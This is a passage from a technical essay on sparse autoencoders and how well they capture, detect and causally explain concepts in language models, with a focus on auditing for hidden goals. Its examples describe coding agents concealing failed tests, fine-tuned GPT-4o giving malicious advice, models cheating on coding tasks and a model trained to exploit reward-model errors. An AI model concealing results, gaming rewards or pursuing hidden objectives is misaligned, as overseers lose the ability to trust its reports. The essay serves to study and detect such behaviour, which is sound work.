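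This rule fails under absorption, because an absorbed child is active exactly where its parent is inactive. Comparing the child with a parent from a narrower dictionary can still show that the two are related. For example, in the children's-story SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, the "Lily" latent would pass the test against the latent for female words in the 300-latent dictionary but fail it against the one in the 1,000-latent dictionary.

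Both searches will miss some members. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten latents shared the job of encoding a simple fact, which of two positions a name occupied. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets barely overlapped. Only labels could group such latents, so the investigator should also rank all latents by how selectively they activate on the labelled tokens in the selection half.

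With many latents to choose from, some will look relevant by luck. If each of 131,072 latents were active on a random 0.1% of tokens, each would be active on one of 1,000 labelled tokens on average, but about 11 would be active on seven or more. On the test half, those 11 would be active on only about one token each, so every figure for the family should come from that half.

### Forty latents for one concept

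Suppose the test half contains 100,000 tokens from a coding agent's transcripts, and 1,000 of them involve withholding information from a supervisor. The search has produced 40 latents. The counts below are invented, and each latent's count includes only tokens that no earlier latent covered.

| Latents | Concept tokens added by each | False alarms added by each |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 120 | 10 |
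| 24 precise latents | 25 | 10 |
| 15 loose latents | 12 | 120 |

The family is active on a token if any member is.

| Group | Concept tokens | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best latent | 120 | 10 | 12% | 92% | 0.21 |
| Best and precise latents (25) | 720 | 250 | 72% | 74% | 0.73 |
| All 40 | 900 | 2,050 | 90% | 31% | 0.46 |

The best latent alone is accurate when it fires, but it misses 88% of the cases. The whole group misses only 10%, but two thirds of its alarms are false. False alarms from different latents mostly fall on different tokens, so they accumulate as the group grows, while each new latent finds fewer new cases. Dropping the 15 loose latents lowers recall by 18 points and removes nearly 90% of the false alarms. The investigator should choose which latents to drop using the selection half.

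Size alone doesn't explain the family's recall. At least one of the 40 latents is active on 2,950 tokens, about 3% of the total, so an unrelated group active on as many tokens would cover about 30 of the 1,000 concept tokens by chance.

The precision figures depend on how common the concept is. Suppose a million tokens of ordinary use contain one 20-token passage of concealment. The group of 25 latents would be active on about 14 of those tokens and on about 2,500 others, a precision below 1%. If false alarms were independent, requiring activity on at least three tokens of a 20-token passage would let only about one of the 50,000 passages through by accident. In practice false alarms cluster, because the same odd phrase repeatedly activates the same latent, so the investigator has to measure the rate of accidental passes on ordinary transcripts.

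The natural comparison for a family of latents is a linear probe on the raw activations. Shi and colleagues report that probes built on dictionary latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on activations when Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. Even if the probe detects the concept better, the family still helps show which kinds of case make up the concept and which of them the dictionary lacks.

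High recall shows that the group matches the investigator's label, but the label may combine several concepts. To check, the investigator can train the probe on some kinds of case, such as deleted logs and vague reports, and test it on a new kind, such as choosing a tool that leaves no record. If the probe recognises the new kind, the activations share a direction across the cases, which is good evidence that the group stands for one concept. If it fails, the 25 latents may stand for separate habits that only the label connects. The investigator can also rebuild the group in an SAE trained from another seed. Its members will probably differ, so the investigator should compare the tokens that the two groups cover and the subspaces that their directions span.

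## Testing whether the missing part affects behaviour

A group of latents can cover most of the tokens on which a concept occurs and still have little effect on what the model does next. The information in the reconstruction error may likewise affect the output strongly or hardly at all. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the lower end, so a researcher who wants to make a claim near the upper end has to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour.

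### Why variance and influence differ

Let $m$ be a score computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it prefers one next token over another. For a small error $e$, replacing the activation $x$ with its rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ changes the score by approximately

$$m(x) - m(\hat{x}) \approx g \cdot e = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert \cos\theta$$

The gradient $g$ measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the error. The FVU depends on the length of the error but not on $\theta$.

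Suppose an activation in GPT-2 small has length 100 and its error has length 10, so the error makes up 1% of the squared length. Let the gradient have length 0.5. An error that points along the gradient changes the score by 5, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 150, while an error perpendicular to the gradient leaves the score unchanged. A random direction in the 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the gradient, so it changes the score by about 0.2 and the odds by a factor of about 1.2.

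The approximation fails for larger errors. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved activations of GPT-2 small step by step in random directions. The output barely changed at first and then changed quickly, as if each real activation sat on a plateau. One explanation is that the model suppresses small amounts of interference between features. If so, two errors that are harmless separately may do damage together.

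### Splicing errors and the choice of baseline

The loss recovered metric replaces a model's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which measures how the missing part affects the model's behaviour. But any error of that size would do some damage, so the rise in loss doesn't show whether a dictionary's errors are more harmful than others of the same size.

In 2024, Gurnee tested whether the part of an activation that an SAE misses affects GPT-2 small's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that substituting an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than substituting a random point at the same distance from the original activation. For the residual stream, the change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation on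 only one token, so errors accumulating over many tokens did not cause it. The gap also varied widely between tokens, with some reconstructions changing the probabilities about as much as a typical random point and others changing them far more.

The result depends heavily on what "random" means. Gurnee's random points lay in directions drawn uniformly from all 768 dimensions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and the random error has length $\varepsilon$, the average squared change in the score is roughly

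$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2}{n} \quad \text{(uniform direction)}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2\, g^{\top}\Sigma\, g}{\text{tr}\,\Sigma} \quad \text{(direction that follows the covariance)}$$

Suppose a tenth of the directions share 90% of the variance equally, and later layers respond only to those directions. A random error, as in Gurnee's baseline, would on average have 10% of its squared length in them, while an error of the same size that merely resembles ordinary variation would have 90%. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in score, the second error would look about nine times as harmful as the first.

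Heimersheim and Mendel had already argued that uniformly random directions make a poor baseline. They instead moved from the original activation $x$ towards a random activation $r$, drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, though they didn't test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this baseline too. The direction $r - x$ contains $-x$, so moving a quarter of the way gives $0.75x + 0.25r$, which weakens every feature present in $x$ by a quarter. They therefore used the difference between two other activations as the direction.

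| Direction of the step | How the researchers built it | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | every direction equally likely | smallest |
| Random difference | matched random activation minus the original | larger than for the random mixture |
| Random mixture | difference between two matched random activations | larger than for uniform directions |
| Real mixture | difference between two real activations | about the same as for the random mixture |

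Compared with the two mixtures, SAE errors no longer looked pathological on average. At layer 6, errors from SAEs with different L0 values did nearly the same damage as the random mixture. The results varied considerably between layers, though, so the gap did not disappear everywhere. Heimersheim also became less confident in his earlier result that the model is especially sensitive to directions towards real activations, because the subtracted activation may explain much of it.

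The new baseline weakens the case that SAEs make unusually harmful mistakes, but the damage is as large as before. The baseline also doesn't show what the error contains. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is too, so an error made of missing features should do about as much damage as a real mixture. But random vectors with the right covariance also did about as much damage, so this comparison can't separate features from noise. The same problem applies to the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, which Engels and colleagues found to damage predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

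### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

Splicing gives one figure for the whole error at a layer. To find out which outputs depend on it, researchers add the error as a node to a diagram of the computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat every active latent as one node and the error vector as another. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a singular or plural subject, and choose a score, such as the model's preference for "is" over "are". If $e$ and $e'$ are the errors on the two inputs, the estimated effect of the error node is

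$$g \cdot (e' - e)$$

This estimate ignores any part of the error that stays the same between the inputs, however large it is. Marks and colleagues also found that removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and MLP sublayers did less harm.

An error node has no description, and the diagram doesn't show what produced it, so an explanation that traces a path back from the output stops there.

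Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how often this happens in diagrams built from transcoders for Anthropic's models. Besides per-layer transcoders, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore replace a chain of similar ones. Error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss, so each diagram exactly reproduces the model's output on its prompt.

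The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through latents alone, without passing through an error node. Modest losses compound across steps. If latents supply 80% of the influence on the output, earlier latents supply 80% of the influence on those latents, and input tokens supply 80% of the influence on the earlier latents, the score is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

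The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, so 39% of the influence still passed through at least one error node. The team judged that its diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The diagrams also take the attention patterns as given, so even with a replacement score of 1 they would not explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

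### Much variance and little effect

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output instead of reconstructing the activation. Their end-to-end SAEs minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE's output spliced in. A variant also penalises reconstruction errors at later layers, which makes it harder for the spliced model to reach the right output through different computations.

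In GPT-2 small, one direction carried a lot of variance but had almost no effect on the output. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it, while an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's output, used 2. Delisle and Tan later found that SAEs in other models also wasted latents on dominant directions. An ordinary SAE can therefore lower its FVU by describing something the model hardly uses, and an end-to-end SAE can preserve the model's predictions despite a high FVU.

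Lee and Heimersheim tested how strongly latents affect the output at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by pushing activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on the given text. At an L0 of about 30, latents from the plain end-to-end SAE changed the output least, although we might expect end-to-end training to have the opposite effect. Latents from the variant with the later-layer penalty also had less effect than those from the ordinary SAE for small pushes, though the difference shrank for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the model is insensitive to. They also caution that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

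*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the method's reconstructions had higher error than a TopK SAE's but gave the correct next token more probability than the unmodified model did. At 64 active latents, the method's normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the TopK SAE, and its divergence from the original predictions was about 4.5 times as high. According to the paper, the method drops the part of the activation that is irrelevant to prediction, which raises both error measures without degrading the reconstruction.

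That may be a fair description of the method, but someone investigating a model wants to know what the original model would do, including its mistakes, so better predictions are the wrong target. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, and the spliced model gives it 70%. The loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.36, but the spliced model no longer behaves like the original. For this purpose, a high divergence counts against the dictionary even when the loss improves.

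The mismatch can also make comparisons between models misleading. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a self-published research log, compares models of different sizes at fixed sparsity in the middle layers. Explained variance looked better in larger models because their activations had more variance, but the SAEs preserved those models' behaviour less well.

### Little variance and a large effect

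For someone worried about hidden goals, a small component with a large effect on behaviour matters more than a large component with little effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vector for a concept into a remainder and a component inside the J-space, the set of representations of concepts that a model can put into words. The J-space component held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but intervening on it changed the model's answer in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

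Anthropic's summary of the work adds that the model can use these representations flexibly. For example, once "France" is in Claude's J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost higher-order cognitive functions. Average loss on ordinary text might therefore be a poor way to detect that representations like these are missing.

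The experiment shows that a small share of the variance can account for most of a concept's effect, so a low FVU doesn't prove that the error is harmless. It doesn't show what an SAE misses, because Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's vector into parts inside and outside the J-space, not into a reconstruction and its error. An SAE might reconstruct the J-space component well and lose mostly the inert remainder. The 6 to 7% is also a share of one concept's vector, so we can't compare it directly with an FVU of 10 or 20% for whole activations.

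### Replacing several layers at once

A computation usually runs through many layers, so an investigator may want to replace the activations at several of them. The errors then interact. Poduval and colleagues measured the interaction in *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). If $\Delta_S$ is the rise in loss after splicing at every layer in a set $S$, and $\Delta_\ell$ the rise after splicing at layer $\ell$ alone, the interaction is

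$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\ell}$$

For ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, the interaction was strongly negative, especially at low L0. The joint damage was far smaller than the sum of the separate damages, so single-layer tests predicted it poorly.

Their proposed remedy starts from the fact that the residual stream carries most information forward. An SAE at a later layer spends much of its capacity relearning what earlier layers already contained. ReSAE fits a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to the next and trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. It then rebuilds the later activation as

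$$\hat{x}_{\text{later}} = A\,\hat{x}_{\text{earlier}} + c + (\text{rebuilt remainder})$$

| | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia-1.4B, L0 from 40 to 320 | 82.3–90.2% | 78.0–86.4% |
| Rise in loss after replacing several layers in sequence, Gemma 2 9B, L0 of 160 | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

The ranges in the second row cover spacings of four to eight layers between the selected layers. On Gemma, ReSAE did roughly half as much damage as ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, it explained less variance at every L0 but did less damage in sequence at L0 values of 160 and 320, while ordinary SAEs did better at very low L0.

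Part of the advantage may come from the chain of reconstructions, in which each later layer's reconstruction can also use latents from earlier layers. With seven selected layers and 160 active latents in each, ReSAE can use 1,120 latents to rebuild the last layer's activation, while an ordinary SAE can use 160. The total number of active latents across the layers is the same in both.

The remaining damage is severe. When loss rises by 0.74 to 1.09, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to between a third and a half of its original value. With ordinary SAEs, it falls to between a tenth and a fifth. A trace through either set of replaced layers can't be assumed to represent the original computation faithfully unless a check shows that the behaviour of interest survives.

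### Latents that match a feature but stay silent

Researchers often count a feature as found when some latent has a very similar direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) checked whether such latents respond to the feature. He trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers, and the network kept 22 of the features. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and matched each feature to the latent with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. He presented each feature alone 500 times.

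In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90, but two of the matched latents never fired, despite similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of those latents never fired. The abstract's much higher figure of up to 77% refers to 17 of 22 pairs in an earlier run. The body of the paper suggests that most of those 17 fell below the 0.90 threshold, so the lower counts are the better guide.

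The cause is that two rare features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A latent with direction $+1$ fires when $f_1$ is present. Its cosine similarity with the direction of $f_2$ is $-1$, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. But the latent can't fire for $f_2$, because $f_2$ makes $h$ negative and the latent fires only on positive values.

Keeping the sign would remove these matches. Bal also examined only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent might still have responded to that feature. Sun and colleagues found that real SAEs often represent both ends of a line with two opposed latents. Bal's result is therefore better evidence against a careless matching rule than against SAEs in general. When Bal applied the test to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents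 did not activate. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

In the toy network, forcing a silent latent to a negative value strongly increased the feature it had failed to detect. Across the five silent latents in the two SAEs, this effect was 143 to 310 times as large as the average effect on other features. Successful steering with a latent therefore doesn't establish that the latent would detect the feature when the model itself produces it, so investigators need to test monitoring and steering separately.

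### Effects that don't add up

Testing latents one at a time can be misleading even when each latent responds correctly. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept or removed subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and measured the model's behaviour for each subset. They held the rest of the activation fixed, including the reconstruction error. They then calculated how much of the variation in behaviour is explained by an additive formula in which each latent contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others.

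Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce a behaviour. The behaviour scores 0 with neither latent and 1 with one or both. The best additive formula predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, leaving a third of the variance unexplained. When both latents are active, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters.

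The additive formula left a small share unexplained in most of Ma and colleagues' settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was 2%, compared with 12% when they rotated the latents' contributions into other directions within the same subspace. Adding interactions between pairs of latents improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The additive formula did much worse for steering. When they added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B, it left 64% of the variation in performance on difficult exam questions unexplained. Including pair interactions reduced this to 39%.

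They also compared six SAEs at one location in Gemma 3 1B. They measured how badly the additive formula failed by how often it got the direction of a change wrong and by how much worse the subset it selected was than the best one. The FVU on a prompt had rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with these two measures, while the share of variation the formula left unexplained had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43.

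This near-zero correlation shows that a low FVU does not guarantee that the separate effects of latents can be added up, which is a different kind of faithfulness from preserving behaviour when the reconstruction is spliced into the model. The experiment could not show how much behaviour depends on the reconstruction error, because the error was present in every subset.

### Restoring the latents and the error separately

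An investigator who has examples of a particular behaviour can test the missing part directly. The procedure takes two runs of the model. One shows the behaviour, for example a coding agent about to write a report that conceals a failed test. The other is a reference run, as similar as possible, in which the agent reports honestly. At the chosen layer and token, the dictionary splits each activation into its reconstruction and its error:

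$$x = \hat{x} + e \quad \text{(concealing run)}, \qquad x' = \hat{x}' + e' \quad \text{(reference run)}$$

The investigator then runs the model on the concealing prompt with each of four different activations in that place, sampling 500 continuations for each. The following results are an invented example.

| Activation | What comes from the concealing run | Continuations that conceal | Share recovered |
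|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{x}' + e'$ | neither part | 10% | 0 |
| $\hat{x} + e'$ | latents only | 30% | 0.40 |
| $\hat{x}' + e$ | error only | 25% | 0.30 |
| $\hat{x} + e$ | both parts | 60% | 1 |

The share recovered is the rise above the first row divided by the full rise of 50 percentage points. The latents alone recover 40% of the behaviour and the error alone recovers 30%. With 500 continuations per row, the 40% has a margin of about 10 points either way. The remaining 30% seems to need both parts together, but this depends on the scale. In log-odds, the latents recover 52% and the error 42%, which leaves an interaction of only 6%. The investigator should choose the scale before the test and avoid drawing conclusions from an interaction that disappears on the other scale.

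Different results call for different responses.

| Latents alone | Error alone | What it suggests at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | The dictionary contains most of what the behaviour needs |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | The behaviour depends mainly on what the dictionary misses |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The behaviour needs both parts together |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Each part can produce the behaviour without the other |

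In the last case, an investigator could detect the behaviour from the latents, but blocking those latents would not stop it, because the error would still carry the information.

Using a closely matched honest run as the reference isolates the difference between concealing and reporting. If the investigator used the average activation instead, restoring the latents would also bring back the topic, the grammar and everything else a sensible continuation depends on, and the latents' measured effect would include all of it.

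If the first row of the results still shows the behaviour at nearly its full rate, the test is uninformative at this location. Later layers may be getting the information from earlier tokens through attention, so the investigator should replace the activations at those tokens too. This is easiest when the two transcripts have the same length and differ in only a few words.

The mixed activations also need a control, because the model would never produce $\hat{x}' + e$ by itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, so a mixed activation may change the output just because it is unusual. To check this, the investigator can add to $\hat{x}' + e'$ a random mixture of the kind Lee and Heimersheim used, rescaled to the length of $e - e'$. If this produces concealment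 in 12% of continuations, only 13 of the 15 percentage points that the real error added are specific to it. Repeating the test on many pairs of runs shows whether the result holds beyond one prompt.

To test a feature family with the same set-up, the investigator restores only the family's latents from the concealing run and leaves the other latents and the error at their reference values. If the family recovers 5% of the behaviour while all the latents together recover 40%, the family detects concealment but does little to cause it. The investigator should also run the reverse test, removing the family from the original activation while keeping everything else, because either of two latents may be enough alone to produce the behaviour.

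If restoring the error alone recovers a substantial share of the effect, the investigator can restore only the part of the error that a linear map predicts from the activation. If that part recovers most of the effect, the relevant information is available to a linear readout, and a probe trained on activations from the two kinds of run may find the direction that the dictionary lacks.

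## Looking for a goal that the dictionary may miss or scatter

The restoration test needs two runs that the investigator can already tell apart, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Someone looking for a hidden goal may have neither, since a coding agent's deleted log and vague report may not look connected. A dictionary could fail to reveal the connection because it misses the signal or scatters it over many latents. These two failures should produce different results when an investigator probes, removes or steers with latents.

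### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Let $g$ equal 1 on tokens where the goal influences the model's choice and 0 on other tokens. As before, the dictionary splits the activation into a reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$.

- **Missing signal:** someone who knows $x$ can work out $g$, but someone who knows only $\hat{x}$ can't, whichever latents they read.
- **Scattered signal:** $\hat{x}$ is enough to work out $g$, but only by combining a family of latents. Every single latent is silent on most of the tokens where $g = 1$.

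| Test | Missing signal | Scattered signal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | succeeds | succeeds |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | fails | succeeds |
| Best single latent | fails | finds a fraction of the cases |
| Removing latents | the behaviour persists whichever latents go | one latent changes little, the whole family changes a lot |
| Steering with latents | no latent produces the goal across situations | single latents produce parts of the behaviour |

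The predictions assume that the model represents $g$ linearly at the chosen layer, so they apply only if the probe on the activation succeeds.

A probe on the error can detect a goal even when the dictionary has captured it. Suppose a latent matches the goal exactly and rebuilds it at 90% of its strength. The other 10% is in the error, and a linear probe can scale it up. A probe on the reconstruction is therefore more informative than a probe on the error.

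Neither hypothesis covers a goal that influences the model equally on every token. Its signal would be a constant vector, which the decoder offset would reproduce without using any latent. The signal would add nothing to the FVU, and a probe could not be trained to detect it because no token would lack it. An investigator could find such a goal only by comparing the model with another one, such as an earlier version of itself.

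### Persona latents in GPT-4o

The best-known case of a dictionary revealing something like a goal came from such a comparison. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o (giving it a short round of extra training) on insecure code made it respond maliciously to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI with several kinds of bad advice. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

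They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 latents from this comparison and steered the original model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to every activation at that layer. A grader model scored the answers. They kept the ten latents that most strongly produced misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

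The strongest of the ten latents, called the toxic persona latent, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic dialogue in fan fiction.

The result fits the scattered-signal hypothesis better than the idea of one "evil" latent. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No single latent produced the same mix of misbehaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

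Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit because the investigators had a named behaviour, prompts that elicited it and a grader that detected it. They add that fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned representations were probably among the largest changes in the model.

They also tried using less prior knowledge by ranking latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A person reading 100 descriptions might well have noticed them. But finding which of the 100 affect behaviour would still require a score for the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well an unsupervised method would do at that step.

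The toxic persona latent's activity also rose before misalignment appeared. It increased substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This is good evidence that a latent chosen in one case can help detect a related one, but the researchers needed the known case to choose it.

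### The same search in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models, from Qwen2.5 7B to Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that changes caused by the field itself would cancel out. They took the 200 latents whose activity differed most in each field, read their descriptions, and chose about 30 per model about themes such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), manipulation and sarcasm.

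About 20% of these latents made the aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, one latent for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Each rate comes from 240 answers and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

Random latents from the same top-200 lists almost never caused misalignment. For three of the models, the average of each latent's highest misalignment rate was 0.06 to 0.20% for random latents and 2.2 to 4.6% for those chosen by theme. Choosing by theme therefore helped find latents that cause misalignment. But the size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect, so an investigator who doesn't know a goal's theme can't find the relevant latents just by looking at the top of the list.

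The latents that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from models fine-tuned in other fields. Those models may have become misaligned in a different way, as the scattered-signal hypothesis would predict. An audit therefore has to test both whether a latent can produce a behaviour and whether it can suppress it.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of a chat model and so come closer to having an explicit objective. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on reward models built from Llama 3.2 and compared each latent's activity on preferred and rejected answers. They had GPT-4o rate the highest-ranked latents for relevance to safety, kept 32, and used these as a group to score training examples. New reward models trained with the labels of the highest-scoring examples flipped were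 much worse on safety, while their chat scores hardly changed. The group was useful, but the researchers already knew from the preference data that safety was the target.

An audit is a harder test when the investigators don't know the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams uncovered the objective, using SAEs but also attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The result shows that people can find a planted goal without being told what it is, but not how much the dictionary contributed.

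### Harmful intent and the reconstruction

Detection results are less favourable. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect prompts in which the user intends harm. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. To see whether a probe had learned the concept or only the style of its training data, they tested it on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks it had not seen and harmless requests that looked harmful.

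They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Similar data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on reconstructions, Gemma Scope SAE | lower by 0.0018 | lower by 0.048 |
| Linear probe on reconstructions, SAE fine-tuned on chat | lower by 0.0024 | lower by 0.039 |

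On familiar data, the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstructions did nearly as well as the probe on activations. On new data, it ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on activations. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar data, but did clearly worse on new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

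Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard information relevant to the concept. That is plausible, but the table is also consistent with another explanation. The probe trained on reconstructions may have relied on latents that happened to separate the training prompts, even though the reconstruction contained better information elsewhere. Training a probe on reconstructions of both kinds of data and testing it on held-out prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If its score rose to about 1, the reconstruction would contain the signal, and the original training data would explain the earlier, lower score.

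The experiment also concerns the user's intent, which a harmless model has good reason to represent. It provides little evidence about a model's own goals. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Probing on 113 datasets

The DeepMind result may be specific to one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probing methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test accuracy. The core results were replicated on Llama 3.1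 8B.

In one of their eight tests on shifted data, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, an investigator could find a latent for concealment in English status reports that does not respond to concealment in code comments.

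Dictionary width made little difference to the probes, but a higher L0 helped, so allowing more active latents may do more for detection than widening the dictionary. Eight successive SAE designs showed no statistically significant improvement.

Some earlier work had favoured SAE probes because they can combine evidence from many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of the datasets. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of these datasets. When the ordinary methods could also use several tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

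In one result that favours dictionaries, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text whose output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences marked about 25% of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent outperformed both a probe on 128 latents and an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. Labels for a model's goals are likely to contain errors too, so a latent learned without them can be a useful check.

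A dictionary may contain the model's features even if probes built on it do worse than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a mild advantage. But for an investigator who already has labels, an ordinary probe is usually the better detector.

### Latents that track the words used in reasoning

Reasoning, like a goal, can take many forms that share little vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether latents that respond more to reasoning than to ordinary text actually track reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in response.

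Inserting a few of the words that most activate each latent, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning measurably raised activity in 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the latent, and others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

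The tests were strict. A latent that was right 90% of the time could still fail, because the language model only had to find a few counterexamples. Ma, Liang and colleagues also note that they tested single latents, so reasoning could still be spread over many of them. For an investigator looking for concealment, the results suggest that a latent found by contrasting honest and dishonest transcripts may respond only to phrases such as "no need to mention". The investigator can easily check this by inserting those phrases into honest transcripts.

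### How much of a spread-out signal survives

The same paper gives a mathematical reason to expect such latents. It models an activation as a fixed cue plus a varying part:

$$h = a\,v + b\,r$$

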